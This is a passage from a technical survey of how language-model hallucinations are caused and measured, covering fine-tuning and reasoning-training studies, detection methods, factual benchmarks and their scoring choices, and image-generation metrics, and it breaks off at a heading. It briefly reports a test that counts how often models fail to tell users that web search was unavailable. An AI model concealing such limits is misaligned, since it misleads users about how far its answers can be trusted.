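Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, to test whether training a model on sample answers with unfamiliar facts teaches it to answer without knowing (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, recording its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up, which happened for 36% of the facts. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

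The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, left most unknown facts unlearned and did little harm. After 50 passes the copies had learned everything, and the harm was clear. Across all the runs, a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*.

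Here *K* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, *U* is the same for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. A copy that fits a training set made entirely of unknown facts should therefore score about 28.6%. The measured score was 25.8% after 50 passes, compared with 37.5% when training stopped early. On questions the original model had always got right, this copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

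The study uses accuracy on short questions as a proxy for hallucination, so it does not show how the damage would appear in a long answer. Later research offers a possible mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that the names in newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what a model has learned about earlier ones, and that mixing the old facts back into the training data only partly helps.

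### Reasoning training and factual errors

Results for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini drew attention to another kind of training. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts on people. The earlier model o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for o3 and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It could not fully explain o3's result, but observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%, so o3 gave 29 more answers per hundred questions, with 12 more correct and 17 more wrong.

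Researchers still dispute whether reasoning training causes such errors. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions that do not reason, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The four models trained on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning all improved. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The three trained only by reinforcement learning all got worse on TriviaQA, one of them falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. The five trained only on worked examples each lost accuracy on average over the two tests.

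*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reached a more negative conclusion from several groups of models, including the same DeepSeek pair. On three other tests, it reported far more hallucination after reasoning training. Both findings could be right, since accuracy and hallucination can rise together, as they did with o3. But *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that data, rewards and optimisation all change between the models in such pairs, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the question as open for models that had the full training.

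For a cleaner comparison, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off within the same model. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and the open model Qwen3-32B, and found that reasoning helps them recall even simple facts. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The content of the reasoning also helps. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but found the right one after listing his predecessors.

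Facts recalled in this way can be false, and the final answer tends to be wrong more often when they are. When every fact that the researchers could check in the reasoning was true, 41.4% of final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question, and a gap remained. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so some other difference between the attempts may explain the gap.

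Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models can also learn false facts from their own output. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually bases the reward only on the final answer. A model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" is rewarded even if it wrote along the way that Everest is in Arizona, and the training makes the whole text more probable. They collected such false statements from six open models during training and turned them into multiple-choice questions with the false statement as one option. After the reward, the models chose the false statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

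Whether the model later retracted the false statement in its reasoning made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking an option in a quiz differs from volunteering a falsehood in conversation, but the false statements also became more probable as free text.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain less often. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics, after which the models declined almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely restored abstention in three of the models. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 73% on the researchers' own unanswerable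 problems, and from 1% to 94% on factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. The fourth and smallest model barely changed on the mathematics problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points. But all the solvable test problems were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well on the factual test.

Developers and researchers have since tried other rewards. One method listed in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) scores correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, especially at low reasoning settings. This is one of the few results on a recent product, but it does not identify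 which change in training was responsible. The conversations were also chosen to be difficult, so the result does not show how often the model makes errors in ordinary use.

### Signals that come before a check

Several methods try to predict an error from the model itself, before anyone looks up the answer. The one that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, repeated the Jordan and Batkin test on a small open model from Google. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan, while its top choice for Batkin was "golf" at 12.1%. A developer could flag the second answer for checking. But a token can also have a low probability because a true statement can be worded in many ways. Yao and colleagues also found that calibration was damaged in reasoning models that had only one of the two stages of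 training.

Semantic entropy deals with the problem of wording by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. Suppose a chatbot answers ten times where a minor composer was born. Four answers are "Vienna", two are "in Vienna, Austria", one is "the Austrian capital", two are "Graz" and one is "Salzburg". These are five different wordings but only three meanings, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, is

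−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

Counting each wording separately would give 1.47 and make the chatbot look much less certain than it is. Ten answers that all meant Vienna would score 0, and ten that each named a different city would score 2.30.

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would have the highest possible entropy for three samples. Its ten wrong counts of the letter D would be harder to detect. They were all 2 or 3, so their entropy can't exceed 0.69, which is lower than in the composer example, where most of the answers may well be right. A model that gives the same false answer every time has an entropy of 0, as does a model that always gives the right answer. Models can also encode facts that they rarely produce. For 17% of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues tested on PaLM 2-S, the model's most likely answer was wrong with every prompt, although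 random samples were sometimes right.

The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is a very small version of this method. Going by the scores under the stated penalty, it removed between 3 and 12 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions, depending on the model. Several of the models still gave many wrong answers, which means they had made the same mistake twice.

Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, while it answers questions with known answers. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. A probe needs only one answer, and it could in principle catch an error that the model makes every time. But it has to be trained on labelled examples, and further training of the model can remove the information it relies on. Yao and colleagues tried to read uncertainty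 from the activations of reasoning models. They found that some of it had disappeared in models with only one stage of training, while the full training made it easier to read.

### Comparing each token with a stronger model

Ermilova and colleagues combine probes with token probabilities. The central part of their typicality score is the calibrator, a set of simple probes, one for each common token. The probes are trained on a small model's matches and mismatches with a larger expert model. After training, the expert is no longer needed because the probes use only the small model's activations. The researchers summarise the scores for a whole answer, add summaries of ordinary token probabilities and entropies, and train a classifier on these 15 indicators to predict whether the answer is correct.

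The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of correct answers that the classifier recognises as correct and the percentage of wrong answers that it recognises as wrong. Guessing scores about 50%. The middle column shows the best of six simple measures, such as the lowest token probability in the answer.

| Model and task | Mean token probability | Best simple measure | All 15 indicators |
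|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, medicine | 55.5% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 57.4% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, medicine | 81.2% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, medicine | 50.3% | 59.8% | 66.3% |
| Small custom model, BF programs | 71.3% | 71.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, graded against a reference | 61.5% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, graded without a reference | 68.8% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

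The full set does better in six of the seven rows, though only slightly in some, and the results for programs and mathematics varied widely between test runs. A classifier with 72% balanced accuracy could help decide which answers a person should check first, but it would still misjudge more than a quarter of them.

The table also compares a combination of indicators with single measures, so some of the gain may come from combining indicators. Ermilova and colleagues trained small neural networks on every subset of the indicators and found that the best subset always included at least one indicator that depends on the calibrator. This is weak evidence that the calibrator helps, because fewer than 1% of the subsets leave out all of those indicators. The researchers note that the calibrator's scores improve performance only in combination with the traditional ones.

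The two rows for mathematics use the same 6,845 solutions. The model grader that compared them with the expert's solutions marked 94% correct, and the one that had no reference marked 50% correct. At least one grader must therefore be wrong about a large share of the solutions, and a classifier trained on its labels learns the same mistakes. When the researchers trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on another, the 15 indicators did little better than guessing under either grader.

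The calibrator is also weak on rare words because it covers only tokens that appear at least 1,000 times in its data. For Qwen3-8B in medicine, that was 1,061 of 29,481 distinct tokens. Unusual names and terms, which models are especially likely to get wrong, will often have no score of their own.

When a model makes the same error confidently every time, its token probabilities are high and its samples agree. The comparison with an expert might catch some of these errors, but Ermilova and colleagues report no separate accuracy for them. The model's assessments of its own answers to the medical questions did not correlate with correctness. The largest model they assessed has 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a new calibrator for each new model or field.

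## Factual question tests for text models

Many of the experiments above depended on knowing which answers were correct, and several took their questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. SimpleQA is a benchmark, a test that gives many models the same questions and scores their replies. The score depends heavily on which questions the test includes and on how it counts a model's declining to answer.

### Short questions with a single answer

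The simplest factual tests use short questions with one undisputed answer. SimpleQA also requires that the answer not change over time, which rules out questions about current news; separate audits cover those. A grader, usually a language model, compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model is useful even for grading short answers, because a plain text comparison would mark "the Austrian capital" wrong if the reference answer were "Vienna".

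Such questions are easy to look up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. It also cites an estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, so little room is left for improvement. Without search, the questions can still be hard, as o4-mini's score of 20.6% showed. Google has since produced a revised version, SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of it correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of part of that model's system card.

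AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also scores abstaining above a wrong answer. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one deducts a point, and declining to answer changes nothing. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards any guess.

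### How the denominator decides the result

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40. The table summarizes their results in five ways.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers per question | 60/100 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Errors per question | 30/100 = 30% | 5/100 = 5% |
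| Errors per answer given | 30/90 = 33% | 5/60 = 8% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 5/45 = 11% |
| Right minus wrong | 60 − 30 = 30 | 55 − 5 = 50 |

A is slightly more accurate than B, but B does far better on every other measure. A headline could correctly report A's "hallucination rate" as 30%, 33% or 75%, depending on how it defines the rate.

Errors per question is the chance that a question gets a false answer. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have needs the errors per answer given. The 75% is how often A gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

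That rate can be very low even for a model that gets almost no questions right. A model with 2 right answers, 1 wrong answer and 97 abstentions would have a rate of 1/98, or about 1%, although a third of its answers are wrong. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. The rate can also be high for a model that gets most questions right. With 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, a model would have a rate of 80%, although it answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrong.

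Subtracting wrong answers from right ones also involves a choice, because it assumes that an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If each error loses *k* points, A scores 60 − 30*k* and B scores 55 − 5*k*. A is therefore preferable only when *k* is below 0.2, meaning that a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true in a pub quiz, but it is hardly true when the questions are about drug doses.

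### Scores in late 2026

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Since the first version, the company has removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones, and added new ones. Models answer without web search or other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number graded incorrect, partial or not attempted, so a partial answer lowers the rate just as an abstention does.

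At the start of November 2026, a different model led each of three measures on the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (right minus wrong) at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

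Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and answered the other 36% partly or not at all. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, so its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong, which is roughly 70% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ in much the same way as A and B. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can have answered no more than about 49% of the questions correctly. Since its hallucination rate was also very low, it must have left many questions unanswered.

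Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, and only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new question set than on the old one, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

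Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, model A in the example would earn about 7.3 of the 15 available points and model B about 9.9, but other weights could reverse their order.

### Long answers and supplied documents

Testers can't grade a biography or a legal memo against a single reference answer, so they split long answers into atomic claims, which are statements that can each be checked separately. Fan and colleagues describe the most common tool for this, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). A model extracts the claims from an answer and writes a search query for each one. It reads the short snippets that Google returns, refines the query, and after five rounds decides whether the results support the claim.

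A model can easily inflate the share of its claims that pass by writing less. A biography of three safe sentences could score 100%, so benchmarks of this kind usually also report recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes.

Other tests favor longer replies. HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and correspondingly raises the scores of shorter replies. Even so, GPT-6 Sol, whose answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, scored 3.8 points lower. OpenAI links the drop to details that the shorter answers left out, so the lower score does not show that the model made more false statements.

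Other tests, such as Google's FACTS Grounding, give the model a document and ask for an answer based only on it. They measure whether the answer is faithful to the document, not whether it is factually correct. Fan and colleagues object that such tests also partly measure how well a model obeys the instruction to use only the document.

The result also depends on what the judge is given. In GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, models complete 100 professional tasks using documents that total 4,592 pages. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the judge is given the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the documents. An invented detail can therefore pass if no criterion covers it. A legal test from the same company, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, does check the finished work against its source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every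 other criterion.

### Citations over several turns

HalluHard combines several of these methods. It has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The tested model answers a seed question and then two follow-ups from another model playing the user, which gives three answers to check. The prompts require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

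GPT-5-mini serves as the judge. Unlike SAFE, it can read whole web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until it judges the evidence sufficient, for up to five rounds. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reviews each one as a whole and fails any that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

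The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
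| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped greatly in research and medicine, but with search GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. The averages should be interpreted carefully because they combine shares of claims in three fields with shares of whole answers in programming. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

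Models made up far fewer sources when they could search. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content was more persistent, still affecting 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's with search. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open the PDFs they found.

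This test counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, and without search, a model has to recall both a fact and where it was published. The 60% for Opus 4.5 is therefore not the share of its statements that were untrue. Without search, hallucination rates for the GPT-5 family were as low as about 1% on LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers on well-documented topics, while GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% on HalluHard. The difference comes from harder questions and a stricter definition of failure, but the effect of each can't be determined from these figures.

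In the three fields with citations, hallucination became more common in the follow-up rounds, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later. The models take the whole conversation as input for each answer, including their own mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as conversations moved from building something to fixing one function.

More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across its three settings. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to make errors.

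Fan and colleagues also tested models with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones. This fits the earlier experiments on name recognition, in which a vaguely familiar name could override a model's default of declining to answer. A test made only of invented names would therefore make models look more reliable than they are.

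### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI has changed how it reports hallucinations. Its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gave results on PersonQA, but the hallucination chapter of its GPT-5.6 card has only one test, which uses conversations that users had flagged. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, uses the same approach.

For this test, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model reply. OpenAI then measures the share of replies with any factual error and the share that repeat the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both metrics, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors.

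Test questions drawn from real conversations reflect what people ask better than trivia questions do. But users can report only the errors they notice, so the set may miss a convincing invented quotation. The set also consists of earlier models' weak spots, so a new model with just as many weak spots on other topics would look like an improvement. The GPT-6 models do repeat fewer of the reported errors, but this result does not measure how many new errors they make.

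Another test in the Astra card measures how honest a model is about its sources. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need web search, disables the search tool and counts how often the final message doesn't mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra, though this ratio alone doesn't show how common such failures are.

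Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on fixed sets of questions. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. If all other answers were wrong, it was wrong on 27% of the questions and in 31% of the answers it gave. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. The card also reports that Mythos Preview scored 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. These figures can't be compared with results from OpenAI's test, which uses different prompts and counts any error in a reply.

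### Errors in the tests themselves

Fan and colleagues checked their judge against two postgraduates, who annotated more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The postgraduates agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of the claims. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims, so the comparison is fairly uncertain.

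Even the better judge's verdicts differed from people's on 12.1% of claims. That judge found unsupported content in 29.5% of the research claims Opus 4.5 made with search. If 12.1% of those verdicts were wrong, the true rate could be as low as 17% (if every mistake was a false alarm) or as high as 42% (if every mistake was a missed error). It is probably somewhere in between, but a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the judge's mistakes.

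A judge may also favor models like itself. In HalluHard, GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. It did not score well (its average was 75.9%), but its multiple roles could still have affected comparisons with other companies' models. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies for some of its tests to reduce this bias, but GPT-5.6 Luna alone grades AA-Omniscience. Matching a short answer to a reference leaves less room for favoritism than judging a long argument.

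Wrong reference answers matter most when models score close to 100%. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 97%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because it has memorised the test. Score differences between models with search that score above 95% are therefore very weak evidence of which is more truthful.

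Models may memorise public test questions, because these can end up in their training data. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions and compares scores on the public and private ones. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it reported an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models. This shows that the two sets are about equally hard, but it is weak evidence against leaks, since models had had little time to train on the newly public questions. Much higher scores on the public set in future would be a warning sign.

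### Hard questions and ordinary use

Benchmark makers look for questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. If a model gets 300 of 6,000 questions wrong and the makers then remove 3,000 that it answered correctly, its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. HalluHard also selects for difficulty. Half of the papers behind its research questions had between 5 and 30 citations, and people may seldom ask a chatbot about such obscure papers.

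Test conditions also differ from ordinary use, which can make a product look worse or better than it is. AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, while ChatGPT can search the web by default, so a low score may overstate how often a user would get a false answer to the same question. A benchmark can also make a product look better, because its questions are usually clear and have answers, whereas people leave out details, build in false premises and ask about things that nobody has written down.

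The Intelligence Index is primarily in English, so a good score on it is little evidence of how well a model answers in Bengali or Swahili. *Honesty & Hallucinations* explains that Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview in 12 languages with ECLeKTic, a Google dataset of questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. To answer such a question in another language, a model has to transfer a fact from the language in which it was written.

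## Tests of whether generated images show what was asked and what is true

Many different pictures can satisfy the same request, so an image can't be checked against a single reference answer the way a reply to a short factual question can. Images can also go wrong in ways that need different tests. A generated diagram of the human heart may have smeared lines or leave out labels the prompt asked for. It may also look good and include every label but show the aorta leaving the wrong chamber. Maps and pictures of named buildings can have the same faults. Researchers have many measures of how good an image looks and how well it fits the prompt, but far fewer of whether it is factually accurate.

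### Comparing a set of pictures with real ones

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. The method passes every picture through Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and records 2,048 numbers from a late layer. It then describes each set by the mean of these numbers and by their covariance, which captures how they vary together. With *m* and *C* for the generated pictures and *m*_w and *C*_w for the real ones,

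FID = ‖*m* − *m*_w‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*_w − 2(*C* *C*_w)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. A single picture has no spread to compare, so FID can only score a set, and the 2017 study used 50,000 generated pictures for each estimate. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so a model's FID would stay the same if each picture went to the wrong user.

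If each picture were described by one number instead of 2,048, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1 because its average is wrong. A model with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 also scores 1, because its pictures vary too little. *CADMA* (2026) objects that FID and similar scores don't distinguish between these two faults.

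In the 2017 study, FID rose steadily as the researchers added more noise, blur or black rectangles to the pictures. FID has done less well in comparisons with human judgement. *HYPE* (2019) found a correlation of −0.029 between FID and people's judgements of how real the pictures looked, where −1 would be ideal. It compared so few models that even a correlation of −0.609, for a related measure, was not statistically significant.

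Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger experiment. More than 1,000 participants judged whether single pictures were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses on 41 models. No existing measure correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated pictures for real ones. People generally found diffusion models the most realistic, while FID often ranked GANs, an older kind of image generator, above them. The researchers partly attributed these problems to Inception-v3. On portraits, the parts of the picture that most affected the score were typically outside the person's face. They recommend replacing Inception-v3 with a newer network, DINOv2.

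Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, deliberately made a worse version of the image model Muse by stopping its refinement steps early. The worse version got the better FID score, 18.42 against 21.40. Human raters preferred the full version's picture in 92.5% of comparisons and the worse version's in 6.9%. The researchers also found that FID's formula gives the true distance only if the network's numbers follow a normal distribution, which they don't. In a two-dimensional example, four clusters of points moved further apart while their overall mean and covariance stayed fixed, and the computed distance remained zero.

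FID can also be manipulated. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered it substantially, without improving the pictures, by matching the mix of object classes in the generated and real sets.

FID also depends on the choice of real pictures. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 between 15 and 50 steps to remove noise, and more steps generally made better pictures. With more steps, FID improved against two collections of faces but got worse against three collections of varied scenes. The effect still depended on the collection when they used DINOv2, so changing the network is only a partial remedy. They tested only one generator and measured quality with an automatic score instead of human judgement.

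### Comparing a picture with its caption

CLIPScore can grade a single picture, and it takes the caption into account. It uses CLIP, the model inside DALL-E 2 that converts captions and pictures into embeddings. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as

CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0),

where *c* is the caption's embedding and *v* the picture's. The cosine is larger the more nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In practice it ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3, for example, gives a score of 0.75.

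Hessel and colleagues designed the score for machine-written captions of existing photographs. It detects wrong objects quite well. In 87.2% of cases, it scored a true caption higher than the same caption with one noun changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle".

Generated pictures often contain the right objects in the wrong number or arrangement. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" use the same words, so an embedding that mainly records which things are present will barely distinguish them. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which CLIP-based scores did badly on counting, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. CLIP also guided DALL-E 2's drawing, so a confusion in CLIP's embeddings could cause an error in the picture without lowering its CLIP-based score.

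### Turning a prompt into questions

Many newer tests break the prompt into questions. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model writes questions with known answers, and a vision model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match. Its benchmark has 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

A model given the prompt "three red cubes left of a blue sphere" might produce a picture of three red cubes to the right of the sphere.

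| Question | Expected | Vision model's answer | Probability it gives to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there exactly three cubes? | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Are the cubes red? | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Is there a blue sphere? | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Are the cubes left of the sphere? | Yes | No | 0.1 |

The picture scores 3/4, or 75%, under average scoring and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. The average also depends on how finely someone divides the prompt into questions. With separate questions for the cubes, their number, their colour, the sphere, its colour and the position, the average would rise to 5/6, or 83%, and the all-or-nothing score would still be 0.

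Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, use the vision model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. The ordinary mean of the four probabilities above is 0.70. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is 0.52, because one low value pulls it down more. In their test, a correct picture had a higher geometric mean than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for TIFA's scoring. VQAScore, which uses only the probability of a "yes" when a model is asked whether the image shows the whole prompt, reached 92.4%. The geometric mean still tends to overestimate how many pictures are entirely right. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people found 31.0% of its pictures fully correct.

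All these questions come from the prompt, so they test faithfulness. The heart diagram with the misplaced aorta would pass unless someone who knew anatomy had added a question about the aorta's position.

### What preference votes reward

In a public image arena, users see two pictures for the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons.

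Voters can favour an image for its style, sharpness, fit to the prompt or anything else they notice. Few would know if the aorta was in the wrong place, and a vote doesn't include the reason for it. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators separately whether a picture matched the prompt and whether it was well made, to keep one judgement from influencing the other.

PickScore and ImageReward are automatic scorers that learn from human preferences. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) used several scorers to choose the best of three to nine images from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. Choosing by VQAScore raised human ratings two to three times as much as choosing by the preference scorers, especially for complicated prompts.

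In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found that image models that scored higher for correctness on their test of difficult prompts usually also had higher ratings from votes in three arenas. But the best image model on their test, Google's Nano Banana Pro, ranked in the middle of all three arenas.

### Early experiments on DALL-E 2

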